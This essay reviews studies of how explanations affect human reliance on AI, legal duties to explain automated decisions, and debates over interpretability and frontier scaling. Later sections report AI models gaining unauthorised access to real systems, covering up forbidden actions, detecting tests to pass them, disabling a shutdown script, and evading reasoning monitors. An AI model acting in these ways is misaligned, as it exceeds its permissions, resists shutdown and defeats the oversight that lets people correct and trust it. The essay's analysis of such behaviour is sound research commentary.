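Doctors are experts in their own task, and some regulatory guidance asks for explanations to help them catch a model's mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations do help, using 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

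Clinicians diagnosed two patients unaided and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older, and that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

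| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model seriously reduced clinicians' accuracy, and heatmaps didn't reliably restore it. Clinicians were 2.3 points more accurate on the biased predictions when they saw heatmaps, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. So they were overconfident in the biased model with or without an explanation. This is evidence that heatmaps are a poor safeguard, but it doesn't show that they cause overconfidence.

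A literature review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a clearer benefit, but the AI's advice in that experiment was always correct, so anything that made people agree with it would have improved their accuracy.

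### People without special expertise

The strongest evidence that explanations themselves increase overreliance comes from crowdworkers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 of them to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative, do the same for book reviews, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers made sure the AI was about as accurate as the people, because if it had been much better, even blind agreement would have looked like an improvement.

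The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short written argument for an answer. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words behind its answer highlighted reached 88%.

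That difference is small because it combines two larger, opposing effects. The explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers in both cases. On the law questions, explanations also led people to make more errors when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise those mistakes and so learned to rely on the AI less.

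In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 laypeople to price New York apartments with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same predicted prices for the key cases, but only some saw the formula behind them. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than the others did.

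The effect was real but small. The published test statistics imply that seeing the formula accounted for only about 1–3% of the variation in how much people corrected the price. The effect didn't appear in the experiment where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. People who saw a simple formula followed the model no more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw a more complex model with its workings hidden. Transparency apparently made people worse at noticing an odd case without making them trust the model more in general.

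### When checking is cheap

The best evidence on the other side is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five experiments with 731 crowdworkers. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

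In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where 0 means no effect (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). The same route written out in words ("left, up, right…") was no better than no explanation. When the researchers coloured the rest of the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed the wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw this version. A bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer also led to less overreliance than a bonus of 1 cent.

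Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance isn't inevitable, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified version of this idea, a person checks an answer when

chance that the AI is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer > effort of checking

An explanation that makes an AI's errors easy to see leads more people to check its output, because checking takes less effort. But if the explanation only makes the AI seem more reliable, fewer people check because they think errors are less likely.

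Many interpretability results, like the written directions, are probably hard to check. Even trained people need an hour or two to understand one of the Haiku graphs, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments. Some findings are much easier to check, such as the swap that made Haiku answer "Sacramento", but they are weak evidence about the rest of the model. Developers have far more at stake than 50 cents, which should make them check more carefully, unless other people would bear most of the loss.

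### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on language models mostly repeat the earlier pattern. In a preregistered experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions using prepared answers from a fictional model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as they had with the beer reviews. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. They also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, so at least some participants were reading critically.

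*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested people who had good reason to doubt the AI, because the researchers had given them a crucial piece of information, a rating of "personality fit", and told them that the AI didn't have it. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time with no reasoning shown, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The increase of about four points is modest, but it is in the wrong direction, because participants should have been relying on what only they knew.

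In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers put errors into chains of reasoning and had people read them. Readers' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who trusted the model more found fewer of the errors. Trust may have made them careless, but missing the errors could also have kept their trust high.

The form of the explanation matters too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found that explanations arguing only for the model's answer led to an especially high rate of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Explanations that gave arguments on both sides led to the lowest rate. Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar approach, adding an argument for the AI's second-choice answer whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with the unsure AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly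 improve.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found that explanations from a language model that made plans did not significantly change people's trust in it. The correctness of the plans seemed to matter more. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to judge pairs of answers before and after seeing an explanation. Explanations that named sources raised trust most, but only for factual or technical questions, and some participants ignored explanations on subjects they felt they already knew.

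A language model's written explanation differs from an interpretability result because it usually gives reasons to believe the answer and may not describe how the model arrived at it. The experiments tested how people react to a plausible account that comes with an answer, so they don't show how people would react to a faithful account of a model's internals.

### Why explanations might mislead people

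One possible mechanism is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. A clear chart of a model could create the same illusion, because readers can easily mistake understanding the chart for understanding the model.

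The data scientists who felt confident about charts they couldn't describe seem to fit this account. But among the 197 surveyed, those who were more confident also tended to read the charts more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), so their confidence had some basis. A direct test would be to have them explain the model step by step and then rate their understanding again.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload as the explanation for their apartment results. In their last experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For them, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference, which suggests it had drawn attention away from the apartment. The formula had only two inputs, though, so "distraction" may be a better word than "overload". An attribution graph with dozens of nodes would presumably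 be more distracting.

People may also treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. One of the data scientists reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Brief reasoning also raised agreement with the AI about as much as extensive reasoning did, which fits this idea.

Explanations didn't make people overconfident in every study. The written directions through a maze didn't increase overreliance, the rearranged charts lowered data scientists' confidence in the model, and rules that mentioned race reassured hardly any of the law students. People do respond to what an explanation contains, at least when they know what to object to. The reason a bail model shouldn't use race is widely understood, but hardly anyone would know which circuit in a language model should alarm them.

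### Does expertise protect people?

None of these experiments gave the same task to experts and laypeople, so the two groups can't be compared directly. The results do suggest that the type of expertise matters. The clinicians knew a lot about pneumonia, but they also had to understand what the heatmap showed. The data scientists had experience with models and still mostly misread the charts. The crowdworkers had no special training, but they coped well with the book reviews, where they could recognise a wrong answer.

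Interpretability researchers are experts in their method, so they should misread graphs less often than data scientists misread charts. But they have little experience of what a dangerous model looks like inside, beyond the few models in which colleagues have planted faults. When they judge whether a model is dangerous, the question that matters most for safety, they may be more like the clinicians than the people reading book reviews.

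### From one answer to a whole model

Most of these experiments test whether an explanation changes someone's response to a single prediction, but a developer deciding on a release, or a regulator reviewing one, has to judge a whole model. Only the bail study and the survey of data scientists included questions about deployment, and both used small models that predict one thing about a person. None of the experiments presented participants with a circuit or feature from a language model, and none studied regulators. They therefore don't show how such findings change a developer's or regulator's trust.

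The effect on a release decision could be weaker than in these experiments, because developers usually have weeks of other test results and colleagues who can disagree with them. It could also be stronger, because developers' mistakes are harder to discover. The crowdworkers judging reviews learned after each one whether they had been right, and some changed how much they relied on the AI as a result. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model has no hidden fault may not find out until long after release, if at all.

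A suitable experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give reviewers a file of test results on a model, and give half of them an additional report saying that an internal search of 30% of the model found nothing dangerous. All the reviewers would then estimate the chance that the model contains a dangerous mechanism and say whether they would release it. If the search tools were as good as in the earlier calculation, reviewers who started at 10% should lower their estimate to about 7.8% after reading the report. Those who lowered it to 2% would be overconfident by nearly 6 percentage points.

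## Legal requirements to explain AI and the assurance they give

Governments require companies to explain some of the decisions they make with AI. Critics think that officials and the public treat these explanations as a sign that a system is safe, whether or not the explanations are true. How far that worry applies depends on whether a government makes a company explain a decision to the person affected, makes it document a system for users and regulators, or funds research into how models work inside.

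### Explaining a decision to the person affected

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts important decisions that companies make entirely by computer, such as refusing an online loan application. Where it allows them, people can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to "an explanation" appears only in the preamble, which guides how courts read the law but doesn't create duties, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed.

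The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The company had told her only that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain its reasoning, but the company went to court, arguing that it didn't have to reveal a trade secret.

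The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation. The judges suggested that a company could tell a customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

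The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by high-risk systems, such as those that help banks judge credit or employers choose staff. Under Article 86, they can ask the deployer (the organisation that used the system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even when a person makes the final decision, such as when a bank employee refuses a loan after reading a score. It applies only where no other EU law already grants it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that the GDPR right may overshadow it in practice.

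Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear how far people can rely on it yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the postponement covers the sections that classify systems as high-risk but not the chapter containing Article 86. A bank could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can demand an explanation before then. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to a list of systems in the Act's annex. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list Article 86 among the rules whose enforcement began in August.

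### Documentation for users and regulators

Article 13 of the AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers will also have to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the annex's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changed the dates, gives late technical standards as one reason. A bank may therefore have to explain a system to its customers for sixteen months before the system's maker has to give the bank instructions for interpreting it.

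Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act don't require anyone to identify a feature or a circuit. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and several other developers have signed, doesn't either. Its safety and security chapter relies mainly on behavioural tests, such as benchmarks and attempts to make a model misbehave. Transparency into a model's written reasoning appears there only as an example of an emerging safeguard.

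California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to use interpretability. The act comes closer to banning safety-washing than to requiring developers to explain their models, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

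### Research into model internals

The US federal government has promoted interpretability by promising to fund it, in a passage of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". According to the encyclopaedia article *AI Action Plan*, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, is to launch a development programme with two civilian bodies, and the next national research plan is to give these subjects priority. The plan's reasoning is that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

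Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* treats this call for investment as central to the plan. But the call places no duty on developers, so no company can claim to have complied with it. Any false assurance from the research will come from somebody overselling the results, as Andreessen Horowitz did to the House of Lords. A legal duty can create false assurance even if nobody oversells the results.

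### How compliance could pass for safety

The argument against explanation duties has four steps:

1. The law requires an explanation but doesn't specify how anyone should check that it is true.
2. The company meets the requirement with the cheapest acceptable explanation, and nobody verifies it.
3. Officials record that the company has complied.
4. Officials and users take compliance as evidence that the system is safe.

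Lawyers made a similar argument before the GDPR took effect. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) feared that the search for a right to an explanation might be a distraction at best, and at worst encourage a "transparency fallacy". In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they described this fallacy as "an illusion of remedy over a substantive provision". Someone who learns why a bank refused them a loan may feel that the law has helped, but still have no realistic way to challenge the refusal.

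They wanted to keep such rights. In an earlier draft, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2017), they firmly included individual rights among the available tools but wanted more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on people's behalf. The fallacy they describe is also narrower than the four-step argument. It concerns people who wrongly think they have a remedy, which does not by itself show that anyone wrongly thinks the system is safe.

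In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the GDPR does not precisely define a valid explanation. They saw this as a loophole that a dishonest company could use to cover up an unfair model. They defined fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values, and showed that it is technically possible by finding simple explanations that closely matched an unfair model's decisions but looked considerably fairer than the model. The law students who would have deployed a biased bail model had seen explanations much like these.

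*Fair Enough?* (2023) extends the word to simple fairness techniques that give a false impression of ethical compliance, and warns that misplaced trust in them could eventually reduce people's trust in automated decisions. Neither work measures how often companies do this. The words "actually applied" in the 2025 judgment are hard to reconcile with an explanation that omits a factor the model used, so they should narrow the loophole, although somebody still has to discover the omission.

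In the Dun & Bradstreet case, officials accepted an unverified explanation as compliance with the law. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had not given the customer enough information. The company provided nothing more, but when she asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, the council refused, saying the company had already met its obligation. Another court in Vienna later found clear indications that what the company had told her was false. Nothing in the judgment suggests that officials also took the explanation as evidence that the scoring system was accurate.

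Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned against requiring explanations for medical AI in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. A heatmap on a chest X-ray can show which area influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia, but not what the model detected there, which might have been infected lung, the border of the heart, or a texture produced by the X-ray machine. A doctor who sees the right area highlighted will tend to assume that the model used the same evidence a doctor would have.

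Ghassemi and her coauthors wanted regulators to rely on rigorous testing rather than explanations, including tests on patients from places that had supplied no training data. They thought explanations were more useful to developers looking for faults. The later experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports their doubts about heatmaps as a safeguard, but not the further claim that heatmaps create false assurance.

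How much compliance should reassure an official depends on how much harder it is for the owner of a faulty system to comply. Suppose that 20% of systems have a serious fault, and that companies submit an acceptable explanation for 95% of the sound systems and 90% of the faulty ones. The share of compliant systems that are faulty is then

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19

The official's estimate should fall only from 20% to 19%. If officials instead test the explanations, and only 30% of the faulty systems get through, the estimate should fall to about 7%. The file might contain the same explanation in both cases, so an official who looks only at the file could easily be too reassured.

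### What European authorities have seen

At least until a few years ago, many companies seem to have given no explanation. For *The right of access in automated decision-making* (2022), Custers and Heijne surveyed data protection authorities in 30 European countries between December 2020 and July 2021, and 21 replied. They asked what companies provide when people subject to automated decisions request their data. Ten authorities answered the question about how the algorithm works, and seven of them indicated that companies do not generally describe it. Yet about two-thirds of those who answered a separate question considered such a description essential.

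Ten of the 21 authorities reported that companies cited trade secrets or intellectual property when people complained, although the survey didn't ask how often. Only the authorities in Malta and Spain mentioned complaints about information on automated decisions, one each. There may have been others, because about half of the authorities kept no separate statistics on complaints about access to data.

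These are officials' impressions from before the 2025 judgment, and companies may behave differently now. But false assurance from this source was probably not widespread in 2021, because explanations can't reassure people who never receive them. The small number of complaints is harder to interpret, since people may not have known about the right, or may have been too easily satisfied with what they received, as Edwards and Veale feared.

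There does not seem to be a study of whether officials or customers think a system is safer because its owner has met a duty to explain it. The claim that they do is a reasonable guess based mainly on laboratory evidence of over-trust, but it is the least tested step of the argument.

### Records, access and grounds for appeal

Defenders of explanation duties can accept that many explanations are poor and still think the duties are useful, because they give people information they can use to challenge a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the judges held that the main purpose of the required information is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, similarly describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or taking legal action.

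Even a bad explanation can help. The phone customer received a good score that didn't fit the refusal, and this mismatch gave the Vienna court a reason to doubt the company. If the company had been free to stay silent, she would have had only the refusal. The Spanish complaint concerned a bank that had refused someone a credit card and given an incomplete explanation. The authority ordered the bank to give a complete one. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain automated decisions to several drivers whose accounts it had deactivated.

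A written explanation is also a record that someone can later prove false. Under the AI Act, a company that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that must record its reasons therefore takes a risk by inventing them if somebody might check.

These benefits can take years to arrive. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian ruling of 2019, and the Vienna court still had to finish the case. Few people would pursue a case that long over €10 a month. This supports Edwards and Veale's preference for agencies that act on people's behalf, because one official inquiry could examine a scoring system for all its customers at once.

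The same law can also produce both benefits and false assurance. A determined customer may use an explanation to win an appeal, while a thousand others find theirs plausible and never look further. Evidence that some appeals succeed therefore doesn't refute the critics, but it is a reason for governments to keep the duty to explain, since without it the determined customer would lose the appeal and the others would know even less.

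### Testing whether an explanation is true

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who worked out what the company would have to disclose for its account to be verified: the data it had used about the customer, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, the range of data that would earn the same value, and a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Someone could then recompute her score and check whether the company had used the same rule for other people.

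The Court of Justice didn't give the customer a general right to all of this, and she might have understood little of the formula. But the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand any information they need from a company. It could work well to give the customer a short explanation and the authority the means to check it. But these checks aren't routine, because authorities can check an explanation but don't have to check each one.

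Officials can test an explanation by changing one factor at a time, as interpretability researchers do when they suppress a feature. If the explanation leaves out race, they can rerun a sample of real cases with only the recorded race altered. Any change in the decisions shows that the explanation left out something the model uses. Comparing the explanation with past decisions is not enough, because the misleading rules in the bail experiment agreed with the biased model almost every time.

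Officials should choose the cases themselves, after the company has committed itself to an explanation, so that it can't tailor one to the test. The sample needn't be large. If altering race changes 5% of decisions, the chance that 60 random cases will include at least one change is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

This test would miss a model that discriminates through a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, unless officials altered the postcode too.

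The judges suggested that companies describe how different data would have changed the result. This makes checking easier, since officials can enter the different data and see what happens. But a true answer can still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the customer would have got her contract with either a higher income or a different address. A company that mentions only the income tells the truth but conceals that it judges people by where they live.

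Credit scoring is fairly easy to test because a score often depends on a short list of inputs. A language model that screens job applications reads whole documents, and a small change of wording may alter its answer, so officials would have to test many versions of each application. To check a claim about the model's internals, such as that no feature for an applicant's ethnicity affects its choices, they would also need the weights and people able to repeat the experiments. Few regulators have either, and Amodei himself thought interpretability was too undeveloped for governments to require. If a legislature required developers to submit interpretability reports before regulators were able to test the claims in them, it would recreate the loophole that Aïvodji and colleagues found in the GDPR, and hardly anyone outside the company could dispute those claims.

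## Interpretability progress as a reason to keep building larger models

Amodei thought interpretability was too undeveloped for governments to require, but he wanted them to give researchers more time to develop it. His essay also includes part of a common argument for building more powerful models before anyone understands the existing ones.

### The case for continuing

Amodei argues that the forces behind AI are too powerful for anyone to stop, but that people can still choose the order in which they build things and how they release them: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He sees interpretability as a way to steer, and describes it as in a race with model intelligence. He considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work.

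Amodei doesn't say that progress in interpretability makes larger models acceptable, but Anthropic comes closer to saying so in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company argues that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models of the day, because some dangers may appear only in highly capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. It admits that this creates a difficult trade-off, since such research could also speed up the development of dangerous technology.

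Together, the two documents suggest an argument with five premises:

1. Other developers will build very powerful AI whatever any one company decides.
2. Interpretability could make that AI much safer.
3. Interpretability can mature in time if enough people work on it.
4. Much of the necessary research needs the most capable models, so someone who cares about safety has to build them.
5. The safety gained outweighs the danger added by one more company at the frontier.

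If all five premises hold, a cautious company that stopped would leave frontier development to less cautious rivals and lose its best way to make anyone's models safer. A company can make this argument while admitting how little it understands, so the argument isn't safety-washing in itself.

Amodei makes three requests to help interpretability mature before truly powerful AI arrives. He wants more researchers to work on it, in rival companies as well as universities. He wants light-touch rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also wants export controls on chips to China, which he thinks could give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could then use part of that lead to get interpretability ready before they build such AI.

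### Stopping and slowing

The request for export controls rests on the assumption that a country with a lead could slow down. But in a footnote, Amodei is quite sceptical that even companies within democracies could slow down to reduce risk, because AI is worth so much money. He compares the attempt to stopping a freight train with your toe. If he is right, American companies would probably use up the lead competing with one another.

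Amodei thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it also means that progress isn't quite as inexorable as he says.

Even if nobody can stop the industry, one company can change its speed. Suppose a company's work brings reliable interpretability forward by i months and powerful AI forward by a months. The time between them then changes in interpretability's favour by

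i − a

months. With i at 12 and a at 3, the company has gained nine months for safety. With i at 3 and a at 6, it has lost three, even though its interpretability research succeeded. Nobody has measured either number. A company with some of the best models in the world probably makes its rivals hurry, so a is unlikely to be zero.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also bet that interpretability would mature within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. If powerful AI came at his early dates, it would arrive three to nine years before the tools for checking it, and a lead of one or two years wouldn't close that gap.

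He answers that the race isn't all-or-nothing, because every advance helps people diagnose more problems. Anthropic's nearer goal of detecting most problems by 2027 fits this answer, but it will be hard to tell whether the company has met that goal, since nobody knows how many problems a model has. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" as the first of five pillars for judging the company's progress. This is a goal, but someone skimming the contents page could mistake it for a finding.

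Detecting a problem doesn't remove it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another such incident in August. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and in Anthropic's three cases a mistake in an outside test environment gave the models internet access.

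Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, so it could have met its target for them and still had the incidents.

### Whether the research needs the newest models

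The best evidence that safety research needs frontier models comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on it, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested (evaluation awareness), and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction. They computed it as the difference between the activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted it while the model worked, the rate of bad behaviour rose to roughly 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on Google DeepMind's change of direction, Nanda says this work became possible only recently, with much more capable models.

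But in this example, scaling created the problem that interpretability then partly solved. The old tests had stopped working because the new model was better at recognizing them. If Anthropic had not built Sonnet 4.5, its researchers would have learned less about evaluation awareness, but they would also have had less need to understand it.

Researchers can also do a lot without building new models. Amodei himself writes that many parts of interpretability don't need huge computing resources, which is why he recommends the field to academics. Researchers can also plant faults such as evaluation awareness in open models and study them.

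Some investigations require only ordinary access to a model and its written reasoning, not access to its internals. A Google DeepMind team looked into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and told it plainly that shutdown did. It then always complied.

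Researchers do seem to need capable models to study, but that doesn't mean every safety-minded company has to build a larger one. A company could give outside researchers access to its latest model, or study it for longer before training the next.

### The field's record

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic interpretability will mature at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that years of effort have produced little insight into how AI systems behave. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. In one example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, but their explanation held up less well when the questions changed slightly.

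Hendrycks and Hiscott think the aim itself is mistaken. They argue that a large model contains too much information to compress into an explanation a person could understand, and that complex systems rarely reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They recommend working from the top down, by finding and changing patterns spread across a whole network. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the argument. Still, the steering vector that worked on Sonnet 4.5 looks much more like his approach than like reverse-engineering.

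The argument about compression is a strong reason to doubt that we can understand a whole model, but a weaker reason to doubt that we can detect most problems, since detecting deception doesn't require a complete description of the model.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay published on Stanford's website, defends the field's record. It credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models. Induction heads are circuits that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. The essay also credits interpretability with better steering of language models, and with better vision models after the discovery of "register tokens", extra tokens that give a network somewhere to store information. It argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks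 learn and behave.

The specific examples are a good answer to the claim that interpretability has been useless. The broader claim is less convincing, because the essay counts informal analysis and trial-and-error as interpretability, and under so wide a definition the field can take credit for most of machine learning. The defence also weakens the case for continuing, because better designs for language and vision models are advances in capability, and the more of them interpretability produces, the larger a becomes.

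### Segerie and Ngo

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote in 2023 that perhaps his main problem with interpretability research was that it implicitly reinforces the idea that people must build powerful, dangerous systems and then align them. He thought it better not to build such systems, and to put more effort into governance and coordination.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that safety by design comes from understanding what happens inside a network, so interpretability serves the goal that Segerie preferred. Ngo also rejected the idea that researchers should avoid useful work because it might encourage others to behave badly. One could make the same argument against seat belts or almost any safety research.

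Ngo is right that the objection proves too much in its general form. But "other people" doesn't fit Anthropic, which pays for some of the best interpretability research, publicises it and also builds frontier models. If a company uses its own research to justify its next model, a critic can object to the justification without condemning the research. Segerie's point would then apply to what companies say about interpretability, and a researcher could answer it by saying publicly that a result doesn't support building a larger model.

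They also disagreed about how to judge young research. Ngo thought it was wrong to ask new science for a path to usefulness, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Segerie answered that this argument would excuse any research programme from scrutiny. Segerie later became more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's team became less optimistic after spending much of 2024 on them.

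### Google DeepMind changes course

In December 2025, that team announced that it had given up pursuing complete reverse-engineering, partly out of disappointment. Nanda and colleagues wrote that progress towards that goal had been slow, in their own work and in other people's, and that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter, such as long chains of reasoning and actions taken over many steps.

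They list several obstacles to anything close to full reverse-engineering:

- Models may spread concepts across several layers as well as across neurons.
- A model that samples its own text, talks over many turns and calls outside tools runs a far more complicated algorithm than one that predicts a single token.
- Sparse autoencoders leave a significant error that shows no sign of going away.
- Models repair themselves when researchers disable a part.

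The team had measured its work on autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It learned little from this in the first half of 2024, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. It learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, the team had expected detectors built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders did prove useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

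The other reasons were new opportunities. Models now show hints of scheming and other behaviour worth studying, and researchers have better ways to plant faults in them. The team also thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, so it favours work that could pay off by then. Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed with more time, and they don't call it useless. Nanda was blunter in the talk, using an expletive to dismiss the field's past pursuit of near-complete understanding as basically useless.

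### Anthropic changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has moved substantially towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

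Lindsey begins with the growing need for interpretability. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted and explain the causes to the public.

Reading what models write is also becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants better monitors that read a model's activations directly.

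In both accounts, the researchers want results sooner because models are advancing quickly. Nanda and colleagues stress how little the old programme achieved, while Lindsey stresses how urgent the new problems are.

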